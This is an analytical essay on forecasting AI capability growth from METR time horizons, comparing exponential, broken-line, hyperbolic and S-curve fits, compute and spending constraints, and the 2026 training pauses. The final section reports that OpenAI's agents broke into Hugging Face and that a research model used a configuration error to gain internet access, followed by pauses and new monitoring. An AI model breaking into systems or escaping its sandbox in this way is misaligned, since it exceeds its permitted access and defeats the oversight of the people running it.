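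The update also provides a new measurement for a small version of the four-step test. This version uses only three systems from METR's January table, GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, to predict the horizon on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The table below gives the predictions from four curve shapes. The last column shows the predictions if Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 256 minutes, the lowest value that METR's March correction would allow.

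| Shape | Prediction with Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes | Prediction with Claude Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line (steady exponential growth) | 16 hours | 13 hours |
| Line with a break at Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 hours | 19 hours |
| Quadratic curve | 43 hours | 24 hours |
| Hyperbola | 70 hours | 28 hours |

The straight line is the best fit to the logarithms of the three horizons. The quadratic is also fitted to the logarithms, so it represents growth whose doubling time keeps shrinking. The hyperbola has the form A/(t₁ − t)^q, where t₁ is the date on which it reaches infinity. Every shape except the straight line passes exactly through the three points, so the points give no reason to prefer one of these shapes over another.

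In METR's update, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours. The straight line falls short of that by a factor of 2.5 or more in both columns, which counts against a single steady rate since 2023. The test can't be used to distinguish among the other shapes, because lowering one reading by 20% changes the broken line's prediction more than switching to the quadratic curve does. The same 20% moves the date when the hyperbola reaches infinity from December 2027 to June 2029. METR's new reading is also less certain than the table suggests, because it comes from a different set of tasks and "about a working week" is a rounded figure.

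A forecast made in advance did somewhat worse than the broken line. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts a prediction for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but the author raised the median guess to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster, and put the 80th percentile at 40. GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached 40 hours four months early.

All of this applies to work that someone can check. Newsroom America reports that one of the judgment tasks in METR's update was to score philosophical arguments, and that the models did worse than people at it. METR has no series of such results going back to 2023, so nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for judgment, let alone test whether it has changed.

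### A possible second break at Anthropic

The public record fits one break in 2024 and a steady rate since, but unpublished data from Anthropic suggest a second break. From August to October 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to its internal results, including those of models it had not released. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main figures. On an index that Anthropic compiles from benchmarks, its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties. It attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

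A one-time jump is easy to mistake for a change of rate. If a company releases one unusually good model and then continues at its old pace, a line fitted across the jump is steeper than the lines on either side of it. The jump can be quite small. In METR's table, a single 1.8-fold gain at any time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 would explain the whole difference between doubling times of 174 and 113 days.

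The suspected jump at Anthropic is Mythos, which belongs to a new and larger family of models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including the unreleased models does raise the estimate, from the 1.7 that Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9.

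dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and came to a view between the two. A jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one matches the data well. He also noticed that two of the unreleased models share their dates with public ones and score within 1.7 points of them. They are probably versions of the same models, in which case they add little independent evidence.

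METR notes that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. It also notes that progress before the speed-up may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence, because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR had found most informative.

Future releases will provide a better test. METR's line for the recent models rises by 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, which implies a rate of about 15 before the speed-up. That index is not the public ECI, so these figures aren't comparable with Epoch's 14. If Mythos was only a jump, Anthropic's next models should return to gaining about 15 points a year, and a year of releases would probably show it. It would take longer to distinguish METR's rate from dprkay's mixture of a jump and a faster rate, about 25 points a year, because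 the two would be only 4 points apart after a year.

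## Telling the early part of a growth curve from the late part

The fourth claim about the knee is that growth has begun to slow toward a ceiling. This is harder to test than a speed-up, because a ceiling has almost no effect on the data until the quantity gets near it. METR's November reading shows no slowdown, but the lower part of an S-curve would also look like steady growth.

### The logistic equation

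A logistic quantity y with a ceiling K follows the equation

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

where r is the growth rate at the very start. In an epidemic, for example, y would be the number of people who have caught the disease and K the number who can catch it. A new infection needs one person who has the disease and one who has not had it yet, so new infections are rare at the start, most frequent in the middle and rare again at the end.

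Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, r(1 − y/K). The table shows how this rate falls for a quantity that initially doubles every four months.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Growth rate, compared with the start | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 4.04 months |
| 10% | 90% | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 75% | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 50% | 8 months |

The quantity takes almost 14 months to grow from 1% to 10% of the ceiling, and in that period its doubling time lengthens by less than two weeks.

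Early data can therefore fit curves with very different ceilings. Suppose two quantities grow logistically from 1 with the same growth rate, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 100,000.

| Period | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| 8 | 204 | 255 |
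| 10 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 12 | 804 | 3,935 |

After five periods the two quantities are 3% apart, although their ceilings differ a hundredfold. Telling them apart is even harder in practice, because the forecaster doesn't know the growth rate either. An exponential curve that grows by 98.8% a period, instead of 100%, stays within about 1% of the middle column for all five periods. The forecaster would need near-perfect measurements to tell that the quantity in that column has a ceiling.

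If a reading can be wrong by a factor of two, the slowdown becomes visible only after the inflection point. Suppose the doubling time is again four months, so that exponential growth would be eightfold in a year. In the year before the inflection point, the quantity grows 4.5-fold, which is close enough to eightfold for one bad reading to hide the difference. In the year after, it grows only 1.8-fold, and the difference is too large for one bad reading to hide.

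### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data to measure how accurately the ceiling can be estimated. Their rule of thumb is that a forecaster with data on at least half of the curve, and errors below 10% on each point, can estimate the ceiling to within 20% with 90% confidence. When the data covered only the early part of the curve, they found uncertainties as high as 75%. Real forecasts will usually be less accurate, because the simulated data followed an S-curve by design. METR's time horizons have errors far above 10%, and nobody knows whether they follow an S-curve or, if they do, how much of it they cover.

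Fitted curves also tend to underestimate the ceiling. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, estimates that he has fitted 15,000 to 20,000 S-curves to historical data, and he warns that every fitting program has this bias. One likely reason is that a logistic curve can bend down to meet a last reading that happens to be too low, but can't bend up to meet one that is too high. To compensate, Modis makes several fits and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

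Some S-curve forecasts have done well. Modis fitted one to American AIDS deaths up to 1988, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic. His curve had a ceiling of 2.3% of all deaths, and the actual share levelled off near there by 1995, before better medicine brought it down. His internet forecast was less accurate. He put the ceiling at 72% of people in the United States, about 67% in the European Union and 33% in the rest of the world. He allowed for a new wave of growth after a decade or so, but internet use has since gone well past all three levels.

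The ceiling also depends on how far back the data go. Modis fitted world population from 1900 to 2009 with an S-curve that levels off at around 9 billion. When he went back to the time of Christ, in steps of 50 years that hide the slowdown of the twentieth century, the ceiling came out at 1.75 trillion people in the year 2700. (He also puts that curve at 23% of its ceiling, which would imply about 26 billion, so one of the two figures must be wrong.)

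### An S-curve fitted to METR's horizons

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published in February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani make the best-known attempt to find a ceiling in AI progress. They argue that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% time horizons of 15 record-setting systems, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so if the fit was right, AI had passed the engineers' knee eight months before the paper appeared.

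Ge and colleagues present this as a correction of METR, which they say had also fitted an S-curve, found an inflection point far in the future, and ruled out an early plateau on that basis. The current version of METR's paper makes a weaker claim. In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues note that the first part of a logistic curve looks much like an exponential. Without signs of levelling off, they write, it is "essentially impossible to predict" when or whether a plateau will come. They had only 12 record-setting systems at the time, and thought a curve with more than two parameters would be more likely to overfit than to predict well.

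The June 2025 date for the inflection point depends heavily on the scale used for the fit. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizons themselves. The longest horizons then dominate the result, as they did with the hyperbola that an amateur analyst fitted after GPT-5, so little more than the last year of data determines the curve. Such a short stretch looks nearly straight, like the middle of an S-curve, so the fit puts the inflection point there.

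Three of METR's January readings are enough to reproduce the effect. Exactly one logistic curve passes through 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. It has a ceiling of 400 minutes and an inflection point in late July 2025, seven weeks after the one Ge and colleagues found. Extended back to March 2023, the same curve gives a horizon of 1.2 seconds for GPT-4, which METR put at 3.5 minutes. The error in minutes is only about 1% of the latest reading, but on a logarithmic scale the curve is too low by a factor of about 170, or more than seven doublings.

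The ceiling is also extremely sensitive to the last reading. The next table keeps the first two horizons and changes only the third.

| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | Ceiling of the curve | Inflection point |
|---|---|---|
| 320 minutes | 6.7 hours | July 2025 |
| 390 minutes | 12 hours | November 2025 |
| 450 minutes | 30 hours | April 2026 |
| 498 minutes | None | None |

The three readings lie on an exponential curve if the one for Claude Opus 4.5 is 498 minutes, and growth is faster than exponential if it is higher. METR's original margin of error for the model includes the value in every row. Even the narrower range Kwa had in mind, which ends at 390 minutes, is wide enough to almost double the ceiling.

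Later systems soon passed the ceiling of the published curve. The ceiling of a logistic curve is twice the value at its inflection point, which for the published curve is in June 2025. The best horizon at that time was between the 60 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 214 minutes of GPT-5, so the ceiling should be between 2 and about 7 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest system in the sample, already had a horizon of more than 5 hours. The later readings for Claude Mythos Preview (at least 16 hours) and GPT-6 Astra (about 40 hours) are well above that range.

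### Base ability times reasoning ability

Ge and colleagues didn't rest their case on that curve alone. Their second model splits the ability of an AI system into two parts:

horizon = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a system can do without first reasoning in writing, and "reasoning" is what that step adds. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and c₁ and c₂ set their weights. For a system that doesn't reason, the reasoning term is zero and the bracket equals 1.

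They think base ability grew exponentially until larger models and more data became too expensive. Reasoning models then arrived and kept the total growing. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. The inflection point for reasoning was still in the future, on 6 June 2026. (It is a coincidence that this is exactly a year after the date from the simpler curve.)

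The paper also contains a theorem about stacked S-curves, represented as k logistic curves multiplied together, with the same initial growth rate and evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, the product grows exponentially, at k times the rate of any one curve. Each curve stops contributing soon after its inflection point, so the growth rate falls step by step. With four curves and an initial doubling time of 4 months, the doubling time would lengthen to about 5.3 months, then 8, then 16, before growth stopped. Data from only the 4-month stretch would lie on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and could not be used to tell how many curves were left.

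In the theorem, growth can only slow down, but METR's record sped up in 2024. The fitted model allows growth to speed up because its bracket adds 1 to the reasoning term. While that term is small compared with 1, it adds almost nothing to the total's growth rate, and once it is large, it adds nearly all of its own growth rate. A new technique can therefore speed up the total's growth for a while before its own contribution flattens.

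To compare the models, Ge and colleagues calculated how far each one was from METR's horizons. The square roots of their figures give typical errors of about 5 minutes for the simple S-curve, 14 for base times reasoning, and 18 for METR's exponential. When they replaced the S-curves in the second model with two exponentials, its typical error was 54 minutes.

These numbers can't be used to rank the shapes, because the models were fitted to different targets. The simple S-curve has the lowest error on the measure it was fitted to minimise, whereas METR's line minimises errors in logarithms and the two-part models maximise the likelihood of the recorded passes and failures. With c₂ close to zero, the two-part exponential model turns into METR's exponential, so it could have matched or beaten METR's 18 minutes, instead of getting 54, if Ge and colleagues had fitted it to the same target.

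Telling the second model apart from METR's exponential takes later data than the first model needs, because the two forecasts stay close until about 3 July 2026. Both were already too low by early May 2026, when METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes would have given a little under 9 hours by then.

In the model, each factor was at or past the halfway mark of its S-curve by 6 June 2026, so neither could double again and the horizon could grow less than fourfold after that date. The seven-month doubling gives a horizon of 9.6 hours on that date, so the limit is below about 38 hours, and probably closer to 20 because base ability should have been nearly flat by then. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is above that limit. One rounded reading doesn't settle the matter, but the ECI hasn't flattened either.

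None of this refutes the idea behind the model. Reasoning may still be a single wave that flattens, but later and at a higher level than the fit implied. Anyone can refit the model to the new readings and get new inflection points, much as Modis got a new ceiling for transistors each time he returned to them. The model would gain support if it were used to predict when reasoning will flatten and at what level, and later systems then failed to pass that level.

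The paper acknowledges most of these weaknesses. It calls continued exponential improvement plausible and says that data alone can't rule out either view. It also notes that every curve was judged on the data used to fit it, that its models have more parameters than METR's, and that nobody has yet validated the assumption that abilities multiply. Its stated aim was to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and it did, although its own dates proved at least as fragile. The version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but its abstract keeps the modest aim and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The evidence supports asking whether growth is exponential, as the first title does, much better than it supports concluding that it isn't.

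### Whether another wave will follow

Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues both trace the growth since 2024 to reasoning models, but Epoch's best fit shows that growth as a new, steeper straight line, while Ge and colleagues model it as an S-curve. None of the eight curves Epoch compared levels off toward a ceiling, so its comparison couldn't have favoured an S-curve. In either case, the practical question is whether something else will drive growth once the gains from reasoning models run out.

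A technique's successor is hard to recognize in advance because it is still small when the old technique is running out. In the smoothest handover that Modis could construct from two S-curves, the new process is 3% complete when the old one is about 90% complete. If both curves are the same size, the new process has by then contributed a thirtieth as much as the old one.

Another approach is to look at how often new techniques have arrived. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander lists the main steps toward today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer design in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in 2024. He wrote it to answer people who think advanced AI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. The last three steps came in the 14 years after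 2010, or one every 4.7 years on average, so needing one more wouldn't by itself mean a long wait.

The gaps in the list shrink from 43 years to 7, 5 and 2. Kurzweil would see this as acceleration, but in Modis's account, the smaller S-curves within a long one last longest in the middle of the process and get shorter toward the end. In his table, a wave that lasts only 0.3 times as long as the longest one means the process is either 13% or 87% complete. By that method, two-year waves after a 43-year one would mean AI is either just beginning or almost finished.

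The gaps are doubtful, though. The list leaves out backpropagation, the method for training networks with several layers, which researchers popularised in the 1980s. Including it would cut the 43-year gap roughly in half. Modis suspected the same crowding of recent events in Kurzweil's chart.

### Plateaus announced too early

Alexander answered Ge and colleagues in May 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve), he accepts that every exponential trend must flatten eventually, but he complains that forecasters keep expecting it to flatten right when they make their forecasts.

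Solar power is his clearest example. A chart by A.E. Hoekstra compares the forecasts in the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* with what happened. In edition after edition, the forecast was that the amount of solar power added each year would stop growing around the date of publication, but it kept rising. Adding the same amount every year is linear growth, so this is also a case of mistaking an exponential curve for a straight line.

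His other examples are United Nations projections of birth rates and the paper by Ge and colleagues. The UN kept projecting that countries' falling birth rates would soon level off, but they kept falling. He shows the paper's curve with a star far above it marking the next AI system to come out.

He chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often plateau forecasts fail. A fair count would also include Modis's forecast for AIDS and exponential forecasts that failed because growth stopped. The cases do show that knowing growth curves tend to flatten doesn't help predict when one will.

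### A rule for unexplained trends

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what produces it. In an epidemic, for example, a forecaster can work from how fast the disease spreads, how likely patients are to recover and how many people can catch it. But a forecaster who understands the mechanism can know that there is a ceiling without knowing when growth will turn. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Predictability* that nobody can calculate the turning point of an epidemic with certainty before it arrives. Forecasts are reliable for a short time, after which the possible paths diverge extremely fast.

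For trends that nobody understands, Alexander falls back on Lindy's law, the rule that something will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. His example is a visitor who reads on a sign when a geyser last erupted. An eruption within the next hour is quite likely if the last one was 10 minutes ago, but very unlikely if it was 100,000 years ago, because the visitor would have to have arrived at the very end of a huge cycle.

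The mathematics is short. Suppose an observer is equally likely to come across a trend at any point in its life. If the trend has already lasted T years, the chance that it will last at least t more is

T / (T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half, so the median trend continues for as long as it has already lasted. Alexander calls this the average, but the distribution's average is infinite because a few trends last enormously long.

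He dates the current era of AI from 2019, seven years before he wrote, so the chance of the trend lasting another two years was 7/9, or 78%. He admits that he doesn't know what it would mean for AI to follow this distribution.

The result depends almost entirely on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Years elapsed by May 2026 | Chance of an end within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 | 3% |
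| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 11% |
| Alexander's starting date, 2019 | 7 | 22% |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 | 54% |

If the question is whether AI will keep improving at all, 2010 or 2019 is a reasonable starting date. If it is whether AI will keep improving at its present rate, the count should start at the last break in the trend, and Epoch's analysis supports a break in 2024. Counting from then, the rule makes a change within two years slightly more likely than not. By late November 2026, the trend had lasted another six months, and that probability had fallen to 48%.

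A trend can also end because progress speeds up. According to Epoch's evidence, that is how the trend that began in 2019 ended in 2024. Both the 22% and the 54% include the chance of a second break upward, such as the one that METR's data from Anthropic may show, so neither is the chance of a plateau alone.

The assumption of a random observer, who looks at the trend at a random moment, is weak too. People ask whether a trend will last once it has become remarkable or has started to worry them, and that may happen more often at some stages of a trend than at others.

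Alexander uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of proof. Anyone who predicts that AI will stop short of some level should either explain the causes, including how fast data centres are growing and algorithms are improving, or accept the rule's default. This is reasonable, but the same demand applies to anyone who predicts that the trend will continue. The default also gives neither side much support, because it changes so much with the starting date.

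Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example of growth that did level off. The record rose through three or four generations of aircraft engine, each improving until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. The record for crewed jet aircraft has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. Pilots had been setting official records for about 70 years by then, so the rule would have given a 3% chance of the growth ending within two years. One unlikely event doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but people who knew the subject could have made a better estimate. Alexander says an engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last type of engine, and an economist could have seen that no country had enough reason to pay for the next one.

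Ge and colleagues offer the same kind of explanation for AI, attributing the flattening of base ability to the prohibitive cost of scaling. They don't estimate that cost or ask how much companies would be willing to pay.

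## What could slow growth: money, chips, power and deliberate pauses

Estimating when the cost of scaling will slow AI down requires looking at the money, chips, electricity and training text that its growth depends on. Companies can also slow down by choice, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, and on a chart this can look the same as a slowdown caused by running out of money.

### Why steady progress needs growing inputs

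The main input is computing power, or compute, which companies use to train models and to run the experiments that improve training methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizons. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute that goes into training, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling A is worth as much as doubling C. E is the compute that goes into experiments. The second equation means that more experiments bring faster improvements, while β allows for ideas getting harder to find. After an adjustment period of some months, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If C and E both grow at rate g, the horizon therefore grows at the rate

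γ·(1 + λ/β)·g

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when A·C rises by 1%. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two model families, each with several sizes trained by the same method. They got about 0.45, which means that doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute if the algorithms stay the same. One estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95. With these two figures, quadrupling compute in a year multiplies the horizon by 3.4. If compute then rises by a fixed amount each year, from 4 units to 7 and then 10, the horizon grows only 1.6-fold and then 1.4-fold. Equal steps on an index such as the ECI roughly match equal multiples of the horizon, so the score rises with the logarithm of compute.

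Whether that is a good return depends on how progress is measured. The philosopher Toby Ord said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute, which he considers a poor return. At a γ of 0.45, the same millionfold increase would multiply the time horizon by about 500, though this is an extrapolation, since the Llama and Qwen results cover only about a ten-thousandfold range of compute.

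The model puts no upper limit on the horizon. If compute stopped growing, researchers would keep improving the algorithms, but more and more slowly, and the horizon would grow roughly as a power of time, like the quadratic quantity in the table of five kinds of growth. If compute grew more slowly, the horizon would settle into slower exponential growth. A shortage of inputs may therefore never produce the S-curve that people expect.

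The exact proportions may be wrong, because two families of models are a small sample and their horizons level off a little at the largest sizes. The derivation also assumes that horizons have grown at a constant rate since 2019, whereas Epoch AI later found strong evidence of a speed-up in 2024. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, their figures imply that horizons double about every six months, which is close to the long-run trend but well above the 3.6 months that Faisal reports from METR's November update. Either compute growth has sped up too, or something else has contributed to the faster doubling.

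Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes the company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing capacity, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to a 2025 OpenAI spending forecast, in which compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under that forecast, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after 2028, when compute grows more slowly.

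These dates now look too late. In a version of the model that allows for the levelling-off, the slowdown delays the one-week horizon by seven years, but GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached a working week in September 2026. The link between the two growth rates may still hold. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the growth of horizons only "somewhat", because companies would invest more in algorithms to compensate.

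### Who pays if spending keeps compounding

Amazon plans $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). Together, these four companies, the largest builders of data centres, plan to spend about $740 billion. They spent $207 billion in the third quarter, 83% more than a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

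Suppose the total now grows by 77% a year, slightly slower than that. The table compares this total with the firms' revenue and the cash they generate, in trillions of dollars.

| Year | Capital spending, growing 77% a year | Revenue, growing 20.5% a year | Cash from operations, growing 29% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.74 | 1.72 | 0.72 |
| 2027 | 1.31 | 2.08 | 0.93 |
| 2028 | 2.32 | 2.50 | 1.20 |
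| 2029 | 4.10 | 3.01 | 1.55 |

The revenue column starts at four times the first-quarter sales in City AM's *Big Tech results* and grows at the latest rate for seven technology companies in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The cash column scales up nine months of figures from Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). It is slightly too high because those figures include the software company Oracle.

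In 2028 the firms would spend almost as much on equipment as they take in as revenue, and in 2029 they would spend a third more. The $4.1 trillion for 2029 is about four times the current American defence budget and roughly 13% of current American GDP. Some of the money would go abroad, and other investors could contribute, but 77% growth can't last until the end of the decade unless AI produces trillions in revenue.

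From January to September, the four firms and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on equipment but generated $542.9 billion in cash, the first such shortfall since 2011. To increase spending faster than their cash flow grows, they now have to borrow or sell shares. They issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months, Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion from shareholders, and Meta is considering raising $95 billion.

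Investors are getting nervous about AI spending. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because of this spending. In the summer, the rating agency Moody's had warned that the spending plans could "threaten credit quality", and the bank UBS had complained of "limited visibility on capex beyond 2027", according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026).

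But customers are paying. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, and Alphabet's chief financial officer expects capital spending to rise "significantly" in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). The same five firms have committed to more than $3 trillion of future leases and purchases, as Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports. Some of those leases run for 30 years, and part of the money is not for data centres. These contracts make a sudden stop unlikely, but the growth rate could halve even if the firms honour all of them.

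Bank forecasts already imply a slowdown. Evercore and Bank of America expect AI spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. A higher Bank of America estimate goes up to $1.16 trillion, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. If these forecasts cover roughly the same firms, spending would grow by 35% to 57% next year. The firms' fourth-quarter guidance of $232 billion also implies a slowdown, since it is 12% above the third quarter, which would compound to 58% over a year.

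By a rough calculation, this would lengthen the time horizon's doubling time from 3.6 months to between 4.3 and 5.3 months. The calculation assumes that compute follows spending and that the horizon follows compute in the proportion Whitfill and colleagues suggest. It also uses an estimate from *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a forum post, that better hardware provides 1.4 times as much compute for the same money each year. The real effect would come later and be less regular, because equipment takes time to install and much of it serves customers instead of training new models. Even at the slowest of these rates, the horizon would grow almost fivefold every year. Given METR's margins of error, a reader might need two years of results to notice the change.

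### Chips, electricity and text

Money buys less compute when parts are scarce. Kim Jaejune of Samsung expects the gap between supply and demand for AI memory chips to widen in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results* (2026), and Samsung's margin has reached a record 72%. When prices rise, spending can keep climbing while the number of chips lags behind, so a chart of capital spending would not show the slowdown. High margins also give chip makers a reason to build factories, so a memory shortage is more likely to delay growth than to end it.

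It is harder to say when a lack of electricity could slow growth. The Business Times describes data-centre power and advanced chips as persistent bottlenecks across the industry. Power matters mostly because securing it adds to the time between planning a site and using it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that such delays are longer for larger projects and will soon slow the growth of compute.

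Suppose a company's compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If a site takes two years to finish, the company has to order about 20 times its present capacity today. If the site takes three years, it has to order about 90 times as much, long before it knows whether anyone will pay for the result. Epoch AI expects investors to respond by building in stages and checking the returns before each one.

Another forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, puts the start of the slowdown between 2027 and 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Training compute would then grow at a quarter to a third of its earlier rate, so repeating the scaling of the first six years or so after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. If growth in horizons slowed in proportion, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 11 to 14 months.

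According to the post, natural text, the human writing that models learn from, is also likely to run out at around the same time, and companies cannot buy another internet's worth of it. They can train on model-written text instead, or use reinforcement learning, which needs tasks with checkable answers rather than more prose. But the post describes signs that current reasoning training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. If so, a shortage of text would eventually hold back reasoning too, and the two factors in Ge and colleagues' model would be less independent than they look.

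### Ord's forecast and the case against it

In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, Ord predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought METR's horizons might keep rising for a while, partly because companies were spending more on running their models and partly because a lot of new compute was about to arrive. He also argued that reinforcement learning improves only abilities that a computer can score and that companies care enough to train, so benchmarks now exaggerate progress elsewhere. The fast growth METR measured in November fits what he expected for 2026, but his forecast for 2027 can't be tested yet.

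*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* responds that growth would stay fast even if AI investment stopped rising as a share of the economy. It estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as tripling compute each year. With hardware also improving 1.4-fold a year, effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years. At a γ of 0.45, the horizon would then double about every 13 months.

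That calculation assumes that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that it comes from experiments, which need compute. In their model, if total compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, algorithmic progress would slow too, and the horizon would double about every 28 months. (Both doubling times could be too long, since the figures behind them also underestimate the present pace.) The disagreement is about how much researchers could still discover without ever larger experiments, and the data do little to settle it. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

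The post adds that developers have twice found a new way to scale when an old one was running out, and may do so again. But Kwa and colleagues warned that the training of 2024 and 2025, which taught models to carry out long tasks, might have brought a one-time gain from easy improvements. Pachocki thinks that as early as 2027, AI may help find better methods for the first stage of training.

So the case for scaling until about 2030 depends on either revenue growing fast enough to satisfy lenders or another method as good as reasoning, while Ord's case assumes that neither will arrive in time. The finances suggest some slowing in 2027 or 2028, but it's hard to infer from them how large it would be. A plateau would also require algorithmic progress to stop.

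### The pauses of 2026

A company that has the money and the chips can still choose to pause. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" and estimates that the company's new monitoring of its models uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. The large run was still on hold when OpenAI published this on 18 August.

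OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause also ended, after 11 days, when OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

In an essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January", and the delay was still in force in early December. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage, in which Amodei gives security and alignment as the reasons and denies that any incident was behind the decision.

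According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller experiments continue and will recover some of the lost time, but Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety work, and more than 100 other employees are due to follow. It will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to build the next one.

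A single pause delays later growth without changing the growth rate. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an 11-day pause makes every later reading 7% lower than it would have been, and a six-week pause makes it 23% lower. Both differences would fall within METR's margins of error. The extra compute for monitoring has a similar effect, because it takes up the same share of the company's compute at every scale.

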